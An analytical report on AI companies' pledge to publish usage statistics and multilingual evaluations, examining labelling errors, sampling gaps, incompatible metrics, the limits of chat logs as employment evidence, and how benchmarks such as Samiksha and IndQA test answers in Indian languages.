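Labelling errors are much more likely than leaks, though less alarming. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, with slang, sarcasm and several subjects at once. Even a low error rate can distort a small category. If 400 conversations in a sample are about programming and 10 are about farming, a model that mislabels just 2% of the programming conversations as farming will add 8 to the farming category, nearly doubling it.

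The results depend heavily on the question researchers give the model. If they ask it to name a problem in every conversation, Anthropic warns, it will find one in each, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Researchers can prevent this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Privacy makes such mistakes harder to catch, because nobody is allowed to read the conversations to check the labels. The outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but Anthropic reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

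Changing the labelling model can also change a company's results. Appel and colleagues measured the share of conversations in which people hand a task to Claude instead of working through it with Claude. The share was 49% when a newer model labelled the conversations and 45% when the previous model labelled the same ones. A company that switched models between two reports could mistake the four-point difference for a change in how people work. To avoid this, it has to keep the old model or relabel the old data with the new one.

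Even a correct label describes the task, not the person doing it, so a student's request for help with a program counts as a programmer's task. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that managers made up 23% of the Claude users who answered its survey, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for many other tasks.

### Users in the wrong place, and users nobody counts

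Companies usually infer a person's country from their internet connection. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so the person can be counted in the wrong place. Some people use VPNs for privacy, and others use them to reach services not offered where they live. OpenAI's map omits countries where it does not operate, but someone in one of them who connects through Singapore could still raise Singapore's figure. The effect could be large for a small country. If it has 1,000 conversations of its own and foreigners route another 500 through its servers, its usage index rises by half. A company can discard traffic from known VPN servers, but this leaves those users out of its data. Misra and colleagues do not list VPNs among the limits of their method, although they do warn that their data are thin for Russia, Iran and partly China.

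Business customers are a larger gap. The 2024 Clio study excluded them entirely. Appel and colleagues added a large part of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude. The June 2026 report also includes such traffic, but only when it goes directly through Anthropic, so it leaves out businesses that use Claude through another company's cloud service. Anthropic also cannot sample data from some customers because their agreements provide that it keeps none.

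OpenAI's main series covers only plans that individuals manage themselves and omits Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI says the data therefore probably understate business and technical use. It publishes separate figures on organisations.

Such exclusions can change basic statistics, such as the share of usage that is for work. Suppose a company handles equal numbers of consumer and business conversations, and 30% of the consumer conversations and 95% of the business ones are about work. If the company is allowed to analyse only the consumer conversations, it will report that 30% of usage is for work, when the true figure is 62.5%.

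### Why the companies' figures do not add up

A labour ministry that wanted to understand AI use as a whole would have to combine reports from several companies, but the three best-known methods are incompatible.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | conversations | messages | people |
| Main source | Claude, including some business traffic | individual ChatGPT plans | visits to many AI services from Windows devices |
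| Work categories | O*NET tasks and occupations | O*NET work activities, for the US only | none |
| Country measure | share of usage ÷ share of working-age population | rank by messages per inhabitant | share of working-age people who use AI |
| Small groups | removed | pooled, with random errors added | given a regional average |

Counting messages instead of conversations can reverse a finding. If one programmer sends 20 messages in a single conversation and five people each ask one question about cooking, programming makes up 17% of the conversations but 80% of the messages.

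Categories with similar names also cover different things. OpenAI's "Technical help" category combines programming with calculation and data analysis, while translation comes under "Writing" and tutoring under "Practical Guidance". Anthropic's occupational groups include one for computing and mathematics and another for education and libraries. Readers cannot convert one set of percentages into the other, because neither company publishes the conversations behind them.

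The sampling dates also affect the figures. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a sample from a single week, and it began sampling continuously only with the June 2026 report. In that report, personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, so a sample that included a public holiday could give quite different figures from one that did not.

Even if companies used identical categories and dates, combining their percentages would require knowing how many conversations each one handles. Suppose one company reports that 40% of its usage is programming and another reports 10%. If the first handles a million conversations and the second nine million, the combined share is 13%. If the sizes are reversed, it is 37%. OpenAI's downloadable files contain only shares and ranks. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) describes files that also include counts, but these cover a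 sample and are not totals for Claude. Many people also use more than one chatbot, so even full totals would count some of them twice.

A shared taxonomy would remove some of the difficulty, but the signatories do not appear to have agreed on one. *Building Momentum*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI a week after the summit, called for standardised monitoring of AI's effects but proposed no list of categories. The "international efforts" mentioned in PTI's account of the pledge could still produce one.

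For now, O*NET is the closest thing to a common standard. It links its detailed tasks to the broader activities that OpenAI uses, so a researcher could in principle regroup Anthropic's American figures and compare them with OpenAI's. The comparison would be rough and would cover only the United States, because OpenAI does not apply O*NET to messages from other countries. India would need either to persuade the companies to apply O*NET more widely or to offer them a list of occupations that fits its own workforce.

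## What the usage figures show about jobs

At least four of the eleven signatories have published usage statistics since the summit: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Only Google's series is new, as the other three began publishing theirs before the summit. It is unclear whether Meta, Amazon, Cohere, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket have published anything similar. They have until June 2027 to do so.

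According to Nolan, the usage pledge is meant to help policymakers understand AI's impact on jobs, skills and productivity. The published figures are much more informative about what people ask AI to do than about whether anyone gains or loses a job as a result.

### Who has published what

Anthropic had published four Economic Index reports before the summit. The fifth, released on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026), used data from 5 to 12 February, just before the summit opened. The June report was therefore the first in the series to use data from after the pledge.

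OpenAI published *How people are using ChatGPT* in September 2025. It launched its Signals series in February 2026, the month of the summit, along with a report on India. It followed with *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) in June and *From asking to doing* (2026), which introduced country-by-country data, in August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes the October release, which sorts work use into 165 O*NET work activities across nearly 100 countries. The first version of Signals did this only for American messages, so researchers can now also attempt comparisons with Anthropic's figures outside the United States.

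Microsoft also started publishing usage figures before the summit. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, July 2025) matched 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot to O*NET work activities. Microsoft's first estimates of how many people use AI also date from 2025, and since the summit it has extended them to the first quarter of 2026. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot, which is useful because the other companies' figures leave out many business customers. The most common goals of the chatbot's users included making decisions, communicating with colleagues and documenting information.

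Google published its first study, ATLAS, in July 2026. It is the study most likely to have resulted from the pledge, but a project of that size may well have begun before February. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) explains that society needs evidence to guide its decisions about AI, but does not mention the commitments. OpenAI's August release and the main text of Anthropic's June report do not mention them either.

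| Signatory | Before February 2026 | February 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | four Economic Index reports | reports in March and June |
| OpenAI | study of ChatGPT use | Signals, with a report on India and updates in June, August and October |
| Microsoft | study of Bing Copilot, first estimates of AI use by country | newer country estimates, study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat |
| Google | series not yet begun | ATLAS, in July |
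| Meta, Amazon, Cohere, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | unclear | unclear |

### Google's 15 million interactions

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample of these studies, with about 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. The interactions came from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and unpaid use of the service that connects other software to Gemini. Only 14% of the use in the Gemini app and AI Mode was for work.

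People used AI in occupations that account for 88% of American employment. That figure counts everyone in an occupation even if few of them use Gemini, so it is not the share of workers who use AI. In the median occupation with any AI use, Google's data include AI use for 21% of the occupation's tasks. Axios' *Google* (2026), a news report on the study, instead describes the 21% as the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI.

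Iscenko and colleagues also found that AI use rises steeply with pay. An occupation with 1% higher median earnings has over 2.5% higher AI use. Across countries, 1% more income per person goes with 0.9% more use per person. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about an eighth of the other's use per person. But some middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East use AI about as much as Western Europe. The fifth of countries with the lowest use produced only 2% of the conversations.

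The finding most relevant to jobs is that users tried to automate, meaning hand a whole task to AI, in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work, such as design or testing a hypothesis. Axios notes that Anthropic reported more automation. Differences between the products probably explain part of the gap. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which reuses Anthropic's data from August 2025, counts about 40% of queries in the Claude app as automation, compared with 70% of those that came through other software. ATLAS leaves out the content of paid Gemini traffic that comes through other software, where one would expect businesses to automate most. Google's low figure may therefore be a better measure of chatbot use than of AI use at work.

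Iscenko and colleagues write that they found no evidence for claims that AI is about to cause massive automation and displacement of white-collar work. The low automation figure gives some support to the part about automation. But ATLAS contains no employment records, so it could not have shown whether workers were being displaced. The researchers are more careful about entry-level hiring, acknowledging that their study provides little evidence about it.

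### ChatGPT and the falling share of work

OpenAI's October release draws on a million messages a month from adults with individual ChatGPT accounts. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the share of messages about work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Writing fell from 34.1% of all messages to 21.4%.

People may not be using ChatGPT less for work, since the share of messages about work can fall while their number rises. Some employees may also have moved to company accounts, which the series excludes.

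OpenAI also revises the shares after publishing them. Its 2025 study reported that 53% of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024. The current series uses a larger sample, restates the earlier months, and starts at 48.4% in July. Researchers should therefore not treat the two as one continuous series.

*Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is the largest work activity in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. Such activities are harder to connect to particular jobs. OpenAI set aside activities common to many occupations, such as summarising and scheduling, and found that 43.5% of the remaining work messages fell outside the user's own occupation. When a marketing manager asks for a small program, programmers might have less work, or the program might be one that nobody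 would otherwise have written.

### Claude and ChatGPT in India

India is a large market for both OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's Indian business as saying its user base there had doubled since January, though he gave no total. Anthropic analysed 58,098 Indian conversations with Claude on its free and paid consumer plans from 13 to 20 November 2025. India accounted for 5.8% of global Claude use, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per person of working age.

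Claude's users in India are far from typical of the country's population. Software accounted for 45.2% of their tasks that Anthropic could match to O*NET, the highest share in the world. Over half of the Indian conversations came from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, where much of the technology industry is based.

Work makes up a smaller share of ChatGPT use in India than of Claude use. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), which also covers only consumer plans, puts work at about 35% of Indian messages, compared with around 30% worldwide. Anthropic's figure for India is 51.3%, compared with 46% worldwide. Relying on only one of these reports would therefore give an Indian official a rather different picture of what people use AI for. ChatGPT's Indian users are also young. People aged 18 to 24 send almost half of the country's messages, and those under 35 send about 80%.

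Both are useful for planning training, because they suggest that courses for experienced workers outside the software industry would reach people who now use these products little. Anthropic also suggests that teaching people to use AI could bring high returns, because more sophisticated prompts receive more sophisticated answers. That correlation is weak support for the advice, since people who write sophisticated prompts may have more education or ask harder questions, and a short course would change neither.

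Anthropic's productivity figure needs similar caution. The company estimates that Indian users finish tasks in 14.8 minutes that would take 3.8 hours without AI. Nobody timed the work, and Anthropic (2026) explains that it produces such measures by asking Claude questions about the conversations. The estimate also doesn't account for time people later spend correcting mistakes, or for whether they would have done the task at all without AI.

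### From usage to employment

If conversations about bookkeeping doubled in Nagpur within a year, firms there might use the time they save to take on more clients and hire more clerks, or they might stop replacing clerks who leave. The usage figures could be the same in both cases, because a chat log doesn't record hiring or wages.

The logs also omit people who don't use AI, some of whom may be the worst affected. A graduate who can't find work as a bookkeeper sends no messages about a client's accounts. If an experienced clerk loses her job and stops using Claude, she disappears from the figures, while the colleague who takes over her work with Claude's help appears more often. The resulting rise in usage could look like a success.

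Employment figures would help, but they would still need a comparison group. Suppose the number of bookkeepers in Nagpur falls from 1,000 to 900 after local firms adopt AI. In a similar city where few firms have adopted it, the number falls from 1,000 to 940, perhaps because of a weak economy. If the two cities are otherwise alike, AI accounts for about 40 of Nagpur's 100 lost jobs. Without the second city, a reader might attribute all 100 losses to AI.

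*Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's own research from the autumn, draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which a count of conversations in the usage logs could not have revealed. The interviews have no comparison group either, so they cannot establish how much these businesses would have hired without AI.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports on both AI use and hiring at the company. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Over the same period, the share of junior positions in its technical hiring fell. This may be an early sign of what other employers will do, but data from one unusual company is weak evidence about a whole economy.

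### Adding payroll records and surveys

The best-known attempt to fill these gaps is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University, first released in August 2025. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. After controlling for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar fall.

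Payroll data alone could not show how people in each occupation use AI, so the Stanford economists used Anthropic's usage data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work through tasks with it. The decline was concentrated in the first group. This finding is much closer to what a labour ministry needs, because it connects a way of using AI to a change in who has a job.

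The main challenge concerns timing. A review by the American think tank Brookings reports that Iscenko and Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Brookings says a separate group of researchers reached similar results.

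The objection is strong. Allowing for shocks to whole firms does not fully resolve it, because a firm may cut only its junior programmers when borrowing becomes expensive. The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI started the decline, but AI could still have deepened one that began for other reasons, and comparing starting dates cannot show whether it did.

Chat logs are also a flawed way to decide which occupations are exposed, because they leave out people who never use AI and so can't show what share of the workers who do a task use AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, instead used a national survey of American workers, which can give this share because it includes people who never use AI. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones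 they regularly did and which of those they used AI for.

Bick and colleagues compared their results with task figures from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, so each accounts for less than a sixth of the variation in any other. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the companies' software classifies conversations, usually without data on the user's occupation, and so assigns them to generic tasks. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. When a lawyer edits a contract, for example, the software may record the task as editing rather than drafting a legal document.

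Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of exposure built from chat logs are "likely inaccurate", and they list work by Brynjolfsson among the studies that use them. The Stanford result does not depend entirely on these measures, since its main comparison ranks occupations by what AI could do in theory. The criticism applies more strongly to the finding about handing tasks over to AI. The survey is also limited, because it relies on what workers report and covers only the United States.

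For its June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of each person's Claude sessions. One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Concern about job losses was greater in lower-income countries. The linked data also showed that the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

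These are expectations from an unusual group of people. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The survey also left out anyone with fewer than five Claude sessions in the period. People who delegate a lot may be optimistic because AI has helped them, or they may delegate because they were already enthusiastic. Anthropic concedes it cannot fully exclude the second explanation.

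### The case for publishing anyway

Despite these problems, the companies should publish their usage figures. They hold the only detailed records of what people ask their systems to do, and they can release figures within weeks, while official statistics may take much longer to show a change. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, presents Signals in the company's India report as a complement to surveys and official statistics, which is a more defensible aim than measuring AI's effect on jobs directly.

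Outside researchers have already used the data. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, matched scores from the Bing Copilot study to official US employment and wage figures from 2019 to 2024. The study on career choice used 1.9 million Claude queries to estimate how exposed occupations are. OpenAI has combined its own data with a freelance marketplace's, and its *Work at the Frontier* reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours.

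Publishing task data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Bick and colleagues tested the figures for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot but left Google out because its task-level data were not available. ATLAS has the largest sample, but a smaller study with downloadable tables was more useful for this kind of check.

Governments may treat usage figures as employment figures, especially when a company presents them as reassuring. Companies should still publish the figures, because ministers would otherwise have to rely on anecdotes and the same companies' forecasts. A better remedy would be for countries to collect the data that companies cannot. India could survey workers about their tasks, pay and use of AI, using the American survey as a model, and use the companies' figures to follow changes between survey rounds.

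## Testing AI across languages and cultures

The multilingual pledge is about the quality of the answers chatbots give in different languages. Usage figures can show that farmers in Karnataka ask chatbots about crop diseases, but not whether the answers in Kannada are good. Testing quality takes more work than counting conversations, because someone has to write questions in each language, decide what a good answer contains, and find people or software able to recognise one.

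### Why models do worse outside English

Language models learn from text, and most of the text that developers can collect is in English. Kannada has tens of millions of speakers but only a tiny share of the world's web pages and digitised books, so a model has little text from which to learn its grammar, and that text contains fewer facts. An essay by Singh and colleagues in the Carnegie India collection traces the shortage to who writes in a language and who digitises the results.

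Models can make up for some of this by carrying over what they learned in English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that models' internal representations are closer to English than to other languages. Drawing on English may help a chatbot explain photosynthesis in Kannada, but it can also bring in assumptions that don't hold in Karnataka.

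Models can also cost more to use in some languages because of how they split text into pieces, called tokens. To build the list of tokens, software typically starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Kannada word may take half a dozen. Suppose a health leaflet takes 400 tokens in English and 1,600 in Kannada. A clinic that pays by the token would pay four times as much to process the Kannada version, which would also use four times as much of the limited text a model can handle at once. Developers can reduce the difference by giving other languages more weight in the sample.

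A model that writes a language correctly is of little help if it lacks local knowledge. Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026) describes the work of Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, a researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who is working on tests for Indian conditions. One concern is whether popular models would recognise common Indian scams, which involve UPI (the country's instant payment system), one-time passcodes and requests for Aadhaar identity details.

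*How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), found a similar weakness in Claude's and GPT's answers about women in Indian farming. The answers supported equality and suggested opening a bank account or applying for subsidies. They would have been more useful with guidance on the obstacles women face in getting credit or land titles, which a model can fail to provide even when its English is perfect.

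The size of the gap between languages depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) reports that the best models now get similarly high scores on MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam translated from English. On IndQA, which asks about Indian life mostly in Indian languages, the website Parameter reports that GPT-5 scored below 40%. But OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed, so the test was designed to produce low scores.

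*Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, by the translation company LILT, has newer results for programming tasks in ten languages. Claude Opus 5 completed 73.7% of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. These figures are averages over all ten languages, so they don't show how much each model's performance drops outside English.

In its February announcement of a Bengaluru office, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that AI models still perform better in English than in other languages. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "not all the way there yet" with India's regional languages, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI’s Next Infrastructure Challenge*.

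Developers often don't publish precise figures. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the documents for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found no multilingual test results for 35% of them. Eight of the releases were closed models, which outsiders cannot download, and only one of those eight came with a list of the languages its developer had tested.

### Choosing languages and tasks

The pledge lets each company choose its own subset of languages, and the easiest to choose are those that already have tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research India, surveyed existing tests and collected 51 benchmarks containing 242 sets of questions in 219 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details from each benchmark's paper, and people then checked them.

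Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the question sets. The researchers report that 36% of the 219 languages appear in only one set, but they also give the number as 48, which would be 22%. By either figure, dozens of languages have a single set, and if that set is poor, there is no other to compare it with. The collection includes two of the more than 1,400 languages spoken in Oceania.

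The number of languages covered also overstates how thoroughly they have been tested. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the questions into 15 kinds of task. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three. In the most neglected group, over half of the testing consists of translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. A company could truthfully say it had evaluated a model in one of these languages without testing whether the model could follow instructions.

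Multilingual safety tests are especially scarce. In the audit of 23 releases, developers had reported them for only four: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, but Frontier Model Forum reports that they rarely do this training in languages other than English, and then only in a few with plenty of text. A model may therefore behave less safely in one language than in another, and a company that tests only in English won't notice.

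Evaluators should also choose tasks based on how people will use the system. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that offers reproductive health information in Tagalog. They recommend testing it on that subject, with the social barriers that people in the Philippines face in mind, because a general Tagalog test would reveal much less.

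### What translation misses

Once a company has chosen its languages, it can translate existing questions or pay for new ones. Translation is cheaper, since one set of English questions can be reused for thirty languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each question set once for every language it covered and found that 56% were translations from English, 36% were original and 8% were partial adaptations. The share of translations falls to 35% when each set is counted only once, presumably because translated sets tend to cover more languages than original ones.

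Bhatia and colleagues use tuberculosis to show the drawback of translating tests. The disease is common in India, while cases in parts of the West have fallen sharply this century. A Western health test may therefore contain few questions about it, and even a perfect Hindi translation would have the same gap. A model could score 95% on that test without being checked on what it tells someone who has been coughing for three weeks, a possible sign of tuberculosis.

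Even a question that does mention tuberculosis can miss what people need to know. An exam might ask which bacterium causes the disease, and the answer is the same everywhere. But in a sample question from Samiksha, a set of tests for India, someone's brother has tuberculosis and the family wants to avoid catching it at home. Advice to give him his own bedroom doesn't help if six people live in two rooms. The family may also be hiding the illness from neighbours, or may not know that public clinics treat it for free.

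The questions in older English-language tests may also have been in models' training data. A model that has memorised the English answers can do better on a translated version too. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in seven models by having another model reword each question nine times. If a model does clearly better on the original wording than on the new versions, its training data probably included the original.

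They found such signs in 67.9% of the combinations of model and language for PAWS-X, a 2019 test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in 45.5% for MGSM, a 2022 set of maths problems. They found none for MILU, a 2024 test of knowledge in Indian languages. The researchers warn that the method may work less well in languages with little text, because the model that rewords the questions is also weaker in them. Finding no signs in such a language is therefore less reassuring than finding none in English.

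### Writing new questions for Samiksha

Microsoft Research India, the Indian data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, built Samiksha and had native speakers write its questions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which ran from June to August 2025. Samiksha's makers first interviewed five civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, and drew up eight health topics from the interviews.

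Karya then recruited 15 people, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and paid them 10 rupees a question. They wrote 810 questions from scratch and adapted another 780 from the logs of a working chatbot. Some of the questions would be unlikely to appear in an American exam, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue, whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, and what to do in a family dispute where older relatives want a newborn breastfed at once and the hospital's doctors advise against it.

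The method has its own biases. After seeing a sample question about snake bites, several people wrote about rat bites. The writers were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had been to university, so young graduates and students wrote most of the questions about caring for the elderly. The questions from the chatbot's logs often made little sense outside the original conversation.

Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha as an example of working with ASHA workers, the community health workers who serve India's villages. But Hamna and colleagues list only the five organisations and the paid data workers as participants in the pilot. The health workers' preferences seem to have come only through an organisation, which reported that ASHA workers like short answers while patients want longer, more reassuring ones. Health workers may have taken part directly in the later, larger version.

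According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*, that version has over 20,000 questions in 11 languages and four subject areas. Its makers presented results in December 2025, two months before the summit. It builds on an earlier project by Microsoft and Karya, for which *PARIKSHA* reports 90,000 ratings by people and 50,000 by AI models, covering 29 models and 10 Indian languages.

### Marking the answers

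Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, because a program only has to compare the model's choice with the correct one. The same approach works badly for written answers. Tamil, for example, expresses "in" with a suffix, so "in Chennai" is the single word "Chennaiyil". A program that accepts only "Chennai" will mark it wrong. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that several standard scoring methods, developed largely for English, measure quality poorly in languages with many word forms or no fixed spelling.

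People can recognise a correct answer in any form. For the Samiksha pilot, 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from the models Sarvam-M, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They marked "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for whether each answer was clear, helpful, accurate and suitably complete, and recorded a spoken explanation each time. Their ratings show only whether an answer seemed right to an ordinary reader, because they judged accuracy from general knowledge and could easily have missed a confidently stated mistake about tuberculosis drugs.

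Hamna and colleagues also had two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, mark the answers. Both gave average marks near the top of the scale. The human raters gave lower, more varied marks and penalised omissions and subtle errors that the models tended to miss.

The two models' marks correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings, so a model's marks accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's. Some of the mismatch may reflect disagreement among the human raters. People and models still broadly agreed on the order of the three systems, with Qwen3 narrowly ahead of Sarvam-M and Llama last.

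Hamna and colleagues conclude that models could do most of the marking while people check the most important or risky cases. They consider it too slow and expensive for people to mark tens of thousands of answers. Human marking would be slow, but a large signatory could afford it. Evaluators in the pilot earned 20 rupees per task. If each task covers one answer, paying someone to rate ten models' answers to 20,000 questions would cost 4 million rupees, or less than $50,000, plus training and supervision.

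OpenAI uses a model to mark answers to IndQA but gives it much more detailed instructions. The benchmark, released in November 2025, has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, an everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who worked on it include a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor of Bengal's history. For each question, experts also supplied an ideal answer and a list of marking criteria worth different numbers of points.

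Suppose a question about a temple has three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer that meets the first and the last scores 7 out of 10. Checking specific points is easier than judging a whole answer, so IndQA's marks may well be more reliable than those in the Samiksha pilot. A figure for how often OpenAI's judge agrees with the experts would show whether they are, but the company's announcement doesn't include one.

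| | Samiksha pilot | Larger Samiksha | IndQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,590 | over 20,000 | 2,278 |
| Languages | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Subjects | health | four areas | ten areas of Indian culture and daily life |
| Who supplied the questions | 15 paid data workers, partly from chatbot logs | community members | 261 experts |
| Who marks the answers | people and AI models | mostly AI models | an AI model with experts' criteria |

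### One score for each language

A single multilingual score can hide a very poor result in one language. Suppose a company tests a chatbot with 200 questions in each of three languages.

| Language (invented figures) | Score | Share of usage |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85 | 70% |
| Hindi | 78 | 28% |
| Santali | 52 | 2% |
| Simple average | 71.7 | |
| Average weighted by usage | 82.4 | |

The weighted average is 0.70 × 85 + 0.28 × 78 + 0.02 × 52 = 82.4. It is a fair description of what the typical user gets, but Santali barely affects it. Raising the Santali score from 52 to 72 would raise the average by only 0.4 points. The weights are also partly circular, since Santali speakers may avoid a chatbot that is bad at Santali.

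The simple average gives Santali more influence, but the pledge allows the company to drop Santali from the test, which would raise the average from 71.7 to 81.5. Separate scores would at least show readers which languages a company had tested and how the chatbot did in each.

Each score also has a margin of error, because 200 questions are only a sample of everything people might ask. For a test marked right or wrong, the usual formula is:

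margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For Santali, p is 0.52 and n is 200, which gives a margin of about 7 points either way, so the chatbot's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 59. If next year's version scored 57 on 200 new questions, the company could not be confident that it had improved. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, or 800. The formula leaves out errors caused by bad translations or a careless judge, and adding questions would not fix them.

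IndQA has an average of 190 questions per language, so its scores for single languages also have margins of error of several points. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions. A higher score in Tamil than in Odia might only mean that the Tamil questions were easier. The company plans instead to use IndQA to track successive models.

Translated tests use the same questions in every language, so a low score in one language is easier to interpret, but they miss local concerns. A company that wanted to know both which languages its model is weakest in and whether it is useful in Jharkhand would need translated tests and tests built around local concerns.

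Even a small team can publish results by language. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) presents a public leaderboard for each language it covers and invites regional developers to submit their own models and tests.

### What the signatories have done

IndQA and Samiksha both predate the pledge, so they show what some signatories could already do. Anthropic's main project also came first. On 16 February, three days before Vaishnaw's announcement, the company said it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of practical tasks in fields such as farming and law. They are getting help from experts at Indian non-profits, including Digital Green, which works with farmers, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts.

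Anthropic intends to make the tests public and use them to improve its models. Karya's *LLM Evaluation for Microsoft* describes its evaluation work with Anthropic as under way, and the results do not appear to be public yet. Anthropic had already spent six months improving its training text in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. It reported that its models had got better but gave no figures.

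The choice of partners makes sense. Adalat AI, for example, runs a WhatsApp helpline that uses Claude to update people on their court cases, so it can learn what they ask and which legal terms confuse them. But Anthropic supports the helpline, which may make Adalat AI a less demanding critic than an organisation with no ties to the company.

The clearest piece of work since the summit is a Microsoft survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues, which cites the multilingual pledge by title. Bhatia and colleagues were already discussing Microsoft's mapping in April, so the research may have begun before February. The survey comes with a searchable dashboard of tests by language, which other signatories could use to find gaps. The pledge is for companies to evaluate their own systems, but the survey covers benchmarks and other developers' reporting. It doesn't show, for example, how well Copilot works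 in Tamil.

Cohere has one of the better records, though most of it also dates from before the pledge. Uppadhyay and colleagues call its Aya models the most transparent in their audit, with multilingual results in 23 to 70 languages, but they found little multilingual evidence for an older Cohere model, Command R+. The newest Aya model, Tiny Aya, came out in February 2026. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), Cohere launched models at the summit that cover more than 70 languages and can run on local devices.

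The Indian signatories Sarvam AI and BharatGen may have models that are excellent in Indian languages, but outsiders have no good way to compare them with Claude or Gemini. Sarvam released Indian-language versions of four well-known English tests in 2025, covering maths, trivia, yes-or-no questions and general knowledge. But Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the reported evaluation of Sarvam's own model seemed to rely on a newly introduced test with an AI judge. They found no results for it on other widely used multilingual tests, and little published evidence of any kind for BharatGen.

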